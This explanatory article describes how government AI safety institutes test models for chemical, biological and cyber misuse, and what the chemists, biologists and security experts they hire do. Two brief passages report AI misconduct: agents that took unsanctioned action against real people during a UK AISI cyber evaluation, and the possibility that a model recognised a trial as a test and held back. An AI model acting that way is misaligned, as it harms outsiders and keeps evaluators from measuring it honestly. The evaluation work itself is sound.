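# Chemists, biologists and cybersecurity experts as evaluators at government AI safety institutes

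## What are these institutes, and why do they hire scientists from outside machine learning?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and reports the dangers it finds to officials and to the companies that build the systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Much of the institutes' work is testing whether someone could misuse an AI model to help build a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For this they employ machine learning researchers, who study and build systems that learn from data. They also employ domain scientists, meaning chemists, biologists, biosecurity specialists and cybersecurity experts who trained outside machine learning.

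### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and works with the parts of government that already deal with weapons and hacking. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the institute's partners.

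The agenda covers six areas of risk. Chemistry and biology fall under "dual-use science", meaning research that can be used for good or harm. UK AISI gives no detail on this area, and explains more generally that its work is too sensitive to publish in full. The agenda therefore gives outsiders a fair amount of information about how the institute tests hacking, but almost none about how it tests biology.

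No British law requires companies to submit models for testing before release. UK AISI gets access through agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. CEPA attributes some of the companies' trust to the institute's hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories. In return, UK AISI tells the companies about the weaknesses it finds in their safeguards. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary arrangement but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

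### The US centre and its three names

The American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. A wiki entry, *US AI Safety Institute*, puts its first budget at $10 million. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) emphasised a turn towards the potential of commercial AI, with safety testing to continue. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the core mission as unchanged.

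In 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for now, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, so an "SI system" in a CAISSI document is an AI system.

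CAISSI reports to the Director of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. An Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. CAISSI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

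Companies take part voluntarily here too. The earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced further agreements in May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were unreleased at the time. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters for misuse tests because evaluators learn little about what a model could have answered if it refuses a dangerous question. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

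It is uncertain how much of this work the public will see. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). However, its news list at NIST has an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in August 2026, and on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had.

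The White House has its own voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported its completion in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Similar bodies elsewhere

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia also have AI safety institutes. Canada's shares the abbreviation CAISI with the renamed American centre, which causes some confusion. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from these institutes because it enforces a law, the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code of practice under that law commit to assessing several severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

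Many of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI. They have most clearly worked together on cyber misuse. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and the EU took part in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), part of which covered cybersecurity. There is little public evidence of chemical or biological testing by the smaller institutes.

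### What the institutes test

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. With access to tools such as a command line, it can work as an agent, running a program, reading the result and going on to the next step.

A biological AI model learns from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. It outputs a predicted structure or a new sequence, with no explanation in words. Such models can design new proteins, interpret genomes and propose drug compounds, according to UK AISI's job posting *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The concern is that someone could use the same abilities to design something harmful.

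A misuse-risk evaluation tests whether a model gives meaningful help to someone who intends serious harm. UK AISI says its cyber team first works with security partners to identify the kinds of attack that could do great damage. The team then defines what a model would need to do to make such an attack possible, and how much skill its user would need. It writes test tasks based on these definitions, and has built more than 80 automated ones, the hardest of which require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. The institute develops separate frameworks for relating the scores to real-world risk.

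For their work on criminal misuse, UK AISI and its government partners wrote questions that ask for technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without detection. They put these to a range of models and used a language model to sort the replies into substantial answers, unsubstantial answers and refusals. UK AISI acknowledges that this measures only compliance. A long, detailed reply about embezzlement counts as substantial even if anyone who followed it would quickly be caught.

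### Why the institutes want domain scientists

An evaluator needs to know the subject to judge whether the help would have worked. Language models write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is right, and a laboratory method can have errors that are not obvious from reading it. For example, a protocol for growing cells in a dish may list the right reagents and steps in the right order but still fail because it omits how the cells should look before the next step, or because the waiting time suits a different type of cell. The protocol would look complete to a machine learning researcher, but a biologist who has lost cultures to the same mistake will probably spot it. The biologist is drawing on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

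UK AISI makes this argument when it recruits. In summer 2026 it advertised for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* to identify where a model's outputs are "scientifically meaningful versus merely plausible-sounding". The role also requires attention to both false positives and false negatives. If evaluators mistake a plausible answer for a working one, they overstate the danger, and a government may press for limits on a model that scientists use for good purposes. They can also miss a real threat by dismissing a sound answer because it looks odd.

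Domain experts also help decide what to test. Building a biological weapon takes many steps, and some are far harder than others. A model that helps only with the easy ones adds little to what an attacker could already do, however well it scores. Identifying the bottlenecks takes someone who knows where such work usually goes wrong. UK AISI asks its virologists to separate theoretical risk from risk that matters in practice.

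The case for hiring cybersecurity experts is somewhat different. An exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works on the test machine or does not, so a computer can do much of the scoring. But automated tests often miss the most a model can do. A skilled attacker would keep working with the model, correcting it, breaking the problem up and trying again. UK AISI therefore uses what it calls expert probing, in which teams with both cyber and AI expertise work with a model at length to see how much they can get it to do. UK AISI says this better simulates a sophisticated attacker, but offers no figures to show by how much.

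The institutes staff their teams to meet these needs. UK AISI says that virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and policy specialists work with machine learning researchers and software engineers in its chemical and biological team. CAISSI says its staff include cybersecurity and biological security experts, software engineers, AI researchers and measurement scientists.

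Neither list mentions chemists, even though both institutes have a combined chemistry and biology team and CAISSI's mandate includes chemical weapons. The omission may not mean much, because CAISSI calls its list incomplete and UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for applicants, names chemistry among the team's fields. Still, the institutes describe their need for biologists much more explicitly than their need for chemists.

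### Where domain knowledge is not enough

A virologist can read a protocol and find the flaw, but nobody can reliably tell from an amino acid sequence whether a protein designed by a model will work. The evidence has to come from experiments. UK AISI's specialist on biological models is to check computer results against published experiments, biological datasets, expert review and, where appropriate, outside laboratory work. For this post, UK AISI does require a strong machine learning background, including practical experience of training, adapting or evaluating models.

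Much of the remaining work is engineering, such as building the systems that run thousands of test questions, store the results and keep classified material separate. In its £125,000-a-year posting *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*, UK AISI asks for long experience with complex software and cloud infrastructure, and treats computational biology or chemistry software as one of several welcome extras. Getting a model to perform at its best is another technical skill, and a virologist who tests a poorly configured model may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. UK AISI has a separate line of research on this skill.

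How an evaluation is engineered also affects safety. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Knowing how attackers operate helps evaluators design such a test, but they also need sound technical controls and monitoring to keep the agents inside it.

Evaluation also involves statistics. The main distinction in NIST's guidance on the subject, NIST AI 800-3, is between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 60 out of 100 virology questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 60%. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a much larger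 pool, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the generalised accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 50% and 70%. NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a form of regression that can allow for some questions being harder than others, because they can measure this uncertainty more precisely when the analyst specifies them correctly.

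A virologist without statistical training could easily report the 60% and leave out the range. A statistician cannot tell from the scores whether the 100 questions resemble the problems someone making a weapon would face.

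## What does a domain scientist do on an evaluation team?

A domain scientist helps decide what to test, writes and marks the test, and explains the result to officials. Machine learning colleagues set up the model to perform at its best, run it and analyse the scores. The two groups share many of the decisions. UK AISI's virologist, for example, sits alongside the team's researchers.

### Turning a vague question into a testable claim

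If an official asks whether AI makes it easier for an amateur to do dangerous biology, the team has to specify who the amateur is, what task they attempt, what help they already had and what counts as success before an experiment can answer the question. For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people with little laboratory experience do better at several laboratory tasks with language models than with the internet alone. In the cell-growing task, success meant moving human cells to fresh dishes three times in a row with more than 85% of them alive.

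The domain scientist chooses the task and the standard of success, and describes a realistic user. Machine learning colleagues choose the models and tools, and advise on whether to remove safeguards. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, participants used models without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers.

Evaluators also need to choose the comparison carefully, because the same model could give large uplift over a search engine and none over a rival that is already available. Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet because most people already have internet access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a new model from the AI company Reflection, with an existing model, Kimi K3, to find out how much risk releasing Beam would add.

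Some claims are about safeguards. A few developers of biological AI models publish only part of their method, partly to limit misuse, but this offers little protection if outsiders can rebuild the model from the paper. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test of this that the institute built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

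### Choosing tasks that stand for real bottlenecks

A useful test task covers a step where people get stuck in practice. Biologists often need to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that carries genes into cells. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, splits this job into parts. Models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, even when the instructions did not name them. But they struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Testing only the search would have overstated what the models could do.

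On an evaluation team, the biologist decides which parts of a task are difficult for people and which failures would ruin the result. Engineers build an environment with web search and biology software, where the model attempts the task.

The team also has to choose a type of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, acknowledges that automated question sets cannot meet every objective. According to ExecutiveGov, they work best for structured tasks with answers a computer can verify, and less well for subjective tasks or those involving people. Much laboratory work involves people, so an automated score is often only the first piece of evidence.

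### Writing questions and rubrics

Much of this stage depends on specialists, as CAISSI's work with the company Scale AI shows. Their benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry that could serve either honest research or misuse. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). CAISSI and other US government specialists advised on the benchmark's scope and categories.

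Good questions often start from common mistakes. UK AISI based its image questions on problems a beginner would meet when following a protocol, such as a contaminated dish or a confusing instrument reading.

The specialist also writes the rubric, the scoring guide that lists what an answer must contain to earn each point. UK AISI marks laboratory protocols out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Writing such a rubric means deciding which components are essential and how many points the others are worth. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, two outside specialists worked on the criteria and weights with in-house experts at the firm Nemesys Insights. Machine learning colleagues can then check whether a computer applies the rubric consistently and whether the questions have leaked into the models' training data.

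### Collecting an expert baseline

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same tasks. On UK AISI's private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions per subject, specialists scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models have since scored up to 60% higher than the biologists in relative terms, which is about 61% of the marks (0.38 × 1.6).

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) provided an early baseline in virology, with questions about difficult practical problems in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the expert score at about 22% and the scores of leading models at about 52%.

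The domain scientist decides who counts as an expert for the human baseline, how much time the experts have to answer and what they may look up. These choices can change the baseline score a lot. UK AISI accepted PhD holders and "equivalent professionals", including people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. A group of full-time laboratory scientists might have scored higher on the practical questions.

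Machine learning colleagues have to give the model comparable conditions and run it often enough to measure how much its results vary. UK AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model. There also need to be enough human experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on jobs that combine biology and software, ranks models by their percentile among human experts, but had few experts for the comparison. If only 12 people take a test, each accounts for about 8 percentile points.

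### Grading the answers: a worked example

Suppose a test question describes a student who wants to make harmless laboratory bacteria glow green. The student inserts the gene for a fluorescent protein into a plasmid that also protects the bacteria from the antibiotic kanamycin, adds the plasmid to the bacteria, and spreads them on a plate. The next morning, nothing has grown. According to the question, the plate contained a different antibiotic, ampicillin, which killed the bacteria.

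The team collects 50 answers from language models. Two biologists mark them separately, and each passes 30.

| | Second biologist passes | Second biologist fails |
|---|---|---|
| First biologist passes | 26 | 4 |
| First biologist fails | 4 | 16 |

They agree on 42 answers, or 84%. Some of this agreement would happen by luck. If each biologist passed 60% of the answers at random, both would pass an answer 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would fail it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the graders achieved:

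κ = (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.32 / 0.48 ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0.67 is reasonable for a first attempt, but the biologists should discuss the eight answers on which they differed. They may find that the rubric is unclear. For example, one may have accepted "check your antibiotic" as a correct diagnosis, while the other wanted the mismatch identified.

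Graders can agree perfectly and still use a bad rubric. Suppose an answer needs six of the rubric's ten points to pass, and changing the antibiotic earns only two. In a new batch of 50 answers, 35 (70%) pass. But 14 of these never tell the student to use a plate with kanamycin. They earn their points with other sensible advice, such as testing the bacteria with a plasmid that is known to work. A student who followed them would get another empty plate. If the team makes the right antibiotic a requirement for passing, only 21 answers (42%) pass.

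A statistician who knows no biology can calculate kappa, but would have no reason to treat the antibiotic differently from the other rubric items.

Experts do not have time to mark thousands of answers, so UK AISI uses language models as judges for much of this work. The team can then check the judge against the experts' marks by calculating kappa between the two. UK AISI has also checked the rubric scores by trying some of the protocols in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse risks, argues that existing automated judges lack domain expertise and rely on superficial features of the wording. Its own judge looks up information before scoring, and the evidence that it works better is that it agrees more closely with experts.

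### Judging what a score means for risk

A beginner may not be able to use a good answer from a model. Uplift trials test this directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. In one UK AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would have been about 54%.

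Some trials go beyond written protocols and test people's work in a wet lab. Earlier public trials of this kind, including the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants or fewer. The largest so far, by Hong and colleagues, gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Without protocols or human help, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, starting with using a pipette.

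On the trial's main measure, four of 77 people with language models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. More people with language models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference could also be chance (P = 0.059). They also got further through the individual steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the data after the trial and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

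Computer-based tests can give very different results from the wet-lab trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI on computer-based biology tasks. The models in the two studies came from roughly the same period.

A later analysis makes it doubtful that a lack of practical skill explains the whole gap. One laboratory task was to assemble plasmids. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, which takes no practical skill, and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) made the correct plasmids, so laboratory work appeared to be the main obstacle.

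Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks. Many participants requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with a method that could work, so the success rate for the practical step may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The models often gave bad advice about which pieces to use. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect a new trial could find more uplift.

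Domain scientists choose the tasks for randomised wet-lab trials and define what counts as success. Designing the trials often requires another kind of specialist. In early 2025, UK AISI advertised for a behavioural scientist to help design them, analyse the results and detect participants who cheat or make little effort. Machine learning colleagues also need to consider whether a model recognised the trial as a test and held back, a possibility that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises.

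These studies have no agreed method yet. NIST's draft guidance on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, is open for comments until 22 February 2027. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines that draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

Estimating risk takes more than a precise uplift figure, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection, and AI may not help with all of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found fivefold uplift. This is informed opinion, and nobody has measured it. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, also examines how far evaluation scores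 are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

### Briefing officials

The domain scientist then has to explain the result to people who may read only a page. For the wet-lab trial, the scientist could truthfully write that AI did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished. But an official who read only that might conclude that AI gives no help, which the trial did not show. A better briefing would add that the models dated from mid-2025, that very few people finished in either group, and that the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling of success at a typical task.

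Machine learning colleagues report how uncertain the numbers are and explain how hard they tried to get the model to perform at its best. The domain scientist says which missing step or untested assumption would change the conclusion. UK AISI shares its chemistry and biology findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, so the same result may lead to changes in a model's safeguards or in policy.

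### The cyber counterpart

Cybersecurity specialists go through the same stages, but their tasks are easier for a computer to score. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a short piece of hidden text, the flag.

Specialists use their judgement to choose the weaknesses and set the difficulty of the tasks. UK AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. By October 2025, the best models completed an average of 50% of apprentice-level tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. These figures are over a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

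UK AISI found that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling about every eight months. It measured length by experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. If the experts overestimated every task by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right, but a task they estimated at an hour might take only half an hour. UK AISI's research agenda includes plans to check its difficulty levels against human baselines.

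A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to carry out a series of actions. One of UK AISI's ranges has nine flags that form a multi-step attack. UK AISI reports that models were increasingly able to get the easiest of the first three flags, but rarely the other two. It tested these three flags separately, so the results do not show whether a model could carry out the steps in sequence.

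Much of a model's score depends on its scaffold, the software that machine learning colleagues build to give it instructions and tools. UK AISI raised one model's performance by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold. In expert probing, specialists also assess how little human help a model needs to complete a task.

Realistic evaluations also carry risks. The agents that acted against real people during UK AISI's cyber evaluation had internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most evaluation activity only after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing its test designs.

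### Have the models overtaken the experts?

In UK AISI's tests, a model first beat human experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024. By the time of the trends report, every frontier model the institute was testing could do so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or about 84% against their 44%. *ABC-Bench* found that leading AI agents also match or exceed experts at practical computer work in biology. It is reasonable to ask why experts should mark the work of models that outscore them.

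This is a serious objection to having specialists write and mark ordinary questions. A specialist who marks from memory may reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, and a question difficult for most biologists may be easy for every new model. But an examiner does not have to outscore the candidate. A question writer can spend days on one question, use unpublished laboratory results and ask colleagues, while people who sit the test usually have less time and may be working outside their narrow specialty. For difficult questions, the institutes will probably need fewer general biologists and more people who know one technique very well. Language models already do much of the routine marking.

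The objection is weaker when it comes to deciding whether a test measures the right thing. In the wet-lab trial, somebody had to suspect that a participant who requested the right DNA might not have used it, and then check the notebooks. A current model could probably help read the notebooks, but a high score on troubleshooting questions does not show that it would have noticed the problem.

There is some evidence that models are worse at judgements of this kind. Sehwag reports that in the DualChem tests, models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked what experiment to run next. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but the best met only 40.8% of the criteria, which were tied to what the laboratory actually decided. The test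 had only 20 tasks, which came from a company that works on the problem, and an agent could lose marks for proposing a different experiment that was just as good. The agents also did better with one-sentence hints, so they may have the knowledge but fail to apply it. Future models may apply it better.

Experts disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a model's written advice is more dangerous than many evaluators assume. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so their argument also depends on hands-on expertise.

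## What do the job postings ask for, and how much machine learning do they require?

The amount of machine learning required varies widely, even between posts on the same team. In August 2026, UK AISI told applicants for virologist roles that they did not need to be machine learning researchers, but its advertisement that month for a specialist on biological models required a strong background in machine learning. Its two cyber postings from spring 2026, *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* and *Cybersecurity Engineer*, require programming but no machine learning.

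The US postings vary just as much. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) has no machine learning requirement, but its *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models* (2026) requires machine learning research experience. Its *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* (May 2026) requires a year's experience evaluating AI systems. Its *Biologist* (2024) required experience with specialised AI models for chemistry and biology.

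Many posts also require a security clearance, meaning government permission to see classified material. The relevant UK levels are Security Check (SC) and the stricter Developed Vetting (DV). The US clearance is TS/SCI, which covers top-secret material and specially restricted intelligence.

| Post | Degree | Domain experience | Machine learning | Coding | Clearance | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
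| UK virologist, August 2026 | Relevant PhD or equivalent experience | Pathogens; biosecurity risk assessment | Fluency in AI, no research background | Optional | SC, then DV | £65,000–£145,000 |
| UK biological models scientist, August 2026 | None listed | Computational biology | Hands-on work with biological AI models | Python; PyTorch or similar | SC, then DV | £65,000–£145,000 |
| UK cyber security researcher, spring 2026 | None listed | Practical security work; building test environments | None listed | Strong Python | Baseline checks | £85,000–£135,000 |
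| UK cybersecurity engineer, spring 2026 | None listed | At least one attack-related skill | None listed | Strong Python | Baseline checks | £65,000–£145,000 |
| US biologist for language models, May 2026 | Biology, chemistry or related, or equivalent courses plus experience | A year of chemical-biological evaluations of AI | Experience of evaluating AI systems | None listed | Current TS/SCI | $121,785–$197,200 |
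| US cyber offense specialist, February 2026 | Computer science, or enough mathematics and computing | A year of offensive cyber work | None listed | None listed | Current TS/SCI | $121,785–$197,200 |
| US biological AI models scientist, February 2026 | Does not count | Biosecurity implications of biological AI | A year of research on biological AI models | Implied by the duties | None listed | $121,785–$197,200 |
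| US biologist, October 2024 | Biology, chemistry or related, or equivalent courses plus experience | Computational biology or a related field | Experience with specialised chemical-biological AI models | None listed | None listed | $103,409–$191,900 |

The US pay figures come from copies of the postings on job boards.

### Expert judgement and fluency in AI

For the virologist post, UK AISI accepts a PhD in virology, microbiology, infectious disease or a closely related field, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants must also be "fluent enough" in AI to discuss evaluations and experimental design with researchers and engineers. UK AISI does not define this further, but it probably means understanding, for example, that a model may refuse a question it could have answered, or that a better scaffold can raise its score. Experience with coding, data analysis and command-line tools is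 welcome but not required.

UK AISI also wants someone who has already applied biosecurity principles to emerging technologies, ideally including AI. Many laboratory scientists will find this requirement harder to meet. A virologist who has studied influenza for 15 years but never assessed how someone might misuse a technology does not have this experience.

Wet-lab experience is optional, so a virologist who works mainly at a computer could apply. This is surprising, because much of the case for hiring biologists rests on their tacit knowledge. UK AISI does still expect applicants to reason clearly about tacit knowledge and practical bottlenecks.

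The US cyber offense post also depends mainly on domain expertise. NIST required a year of advanced work such as finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits or reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). It named no programming language, although writing exploits requires programming. Applicants for the higher of the two grades also needed experience explaining to senior officials why a technical capability matters for national security.

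NIST, however, required a bachelor's degree in computer science, or one that included 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science. At least 15 of those hours had to be in mathematics and statistics, including calculus. This probably has more to do with federal job classification than with the work, because NIST advertised the post as a computer science job and such jobs have standard education rules. A self-taught hacker with ten years' experience could apply for either of the UK cyber posts but not for this one.

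### Security skills and Python

UK AISI requires strong Python skills for both of its cyber posts, including experience writing scripts for automation or security tools. The work involves building test environments, so an evaluator may need a script that starts a vulnerable machine, lets the model attack it and checks whether the model found the flag.

For the engineer post, UK AISI also requires experience in at least one area of attack-related work, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), designing cyber ranges, capture-the-flag competitions, building automated testing tools or searching for software flaws. The example backgrounds include a penetration tester with at least a year's experience who has designed challenges or ranges, and someone who builds exercises for a security training company. UK AISI expects successful applicants to meet many of the criteria,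 but not necessarily all.

The researcher post has stricter requirements. Besides practical security experience, UK AISI wants people who have designed, built or operated technical environments for security testing. Someone who has only tested clients' existing networks may not have done this.

Neither posting lists machine learning as an essential criterion, although both jobs involve building scaffolds for AI models. A security specialist would therefore have to learn some of this after joining.

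UK AISI has not always required Python. An older advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, required experience in only one of several areas, which included familiarity with common security tools and communicating research. UK AISI may value programming more now that it has built more of its own ranges and test software, but two adverts are weak evidence of a trend.

### Machine learning applied to biology

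The requirements for the biological models post are almost the reverse of those for the virologist post. UK AISI requires direct experience with models that design proteins, predict their structures or do similar work. Applicants must write Python that others can maintain, and must know PyTorch or a similar software library for building and training neural networks. They need enough biology to tell whether an evaluation is scientifically valid, but deep expertise in a field such as virology or immunology is optional.

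NIST's version of this job is aimed at established researchers. NIST gave "numerous relevant scientific publications" as an example of suitable experience for the lower grade. Its examples for the higher grade included having written a widely used benchmark or model. Applicants at both grades also had to understand what biological AI models mean for biosecurity or national security.

NIST classed this post as an information technology job, so education could not count towards qualifying. This excluded even a PhD, although research done during one might count as experience. The classification also meant that applicants had to show IT-related experience of customer service.

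### Job titles that mislead

A biology degree met the basic education requirement for the "Biologist" job that NIST advertised in 2024, but NIST also required a year of specialised experience that included evaluating or developing AI models for chemistry and biology. For the lower grade, it also wanted experience of working with other federal agencies. The job was closer to UK AISI's biological models post than to its virologist post.

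The 2026 biologist post, which concerns language models, requires a year of experience designing, running and interpreting chemical-biological security evaluations of AI systems, but applicants do not need to have trained a model. The required experience is very similar to the job itself. NIST's examples include writing questions and rubrics, judging models' answers and briefing officials. A scientist coming straight from the bench would not have done this work for an AI system.

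NIST counts unpaid and volunteer work as experience, so a biologist who has helped write a benchmark alongside another job could list it. The experience must add up to a year at a level equivalent to GS-12, an upper-middle grade on the federal pay scale.

Job titles may also put off people who could apply. None of the eight posts has "chemist" in its title, but NIST accepts a chemistry degree for both biologist posts if the applicant has the right experience. Chemists can also respond to UK AISI's open call, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*.

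### Citizenship, clearance and residence

Scientists who meet every technical requirement can still be ineligible. NIST employs only US citizens at CAISI. Applicants for the language-model biologist and cyber offense specialist jobs also had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, because the duties required immediate access to classified intelligence. Americans need a government agency or contractor to sponsor them for a clearance, so a university biologist normally cannot get one in time to apply.

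The biologist posting lists the clearance in addition to the year spent evaluating AI systems. Most people who have both probably already work at national laboratories, security agencies and their contractors.

UK AISI does not expect applicants to its chemical and biological team to already have a clearance. It sponsors them through the process, but they must obtain and maintain the clearance to keep the job. The cyber posts usually require less vetting. Recruits undergo a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a basic check for government staff. For the engineer post, UK AISI also strongly prefers people who would be eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and warns that some roles need more vetting.

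UK AISI has published different residence rules for security clearance on its chemical and biological team. In the virologist posting, it says applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past 5 years for Security Check (SC) clearance, and that Developed Vetting (DV) typically requires around 10 years. In the open call, it says DV requires at least 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 months in a row.

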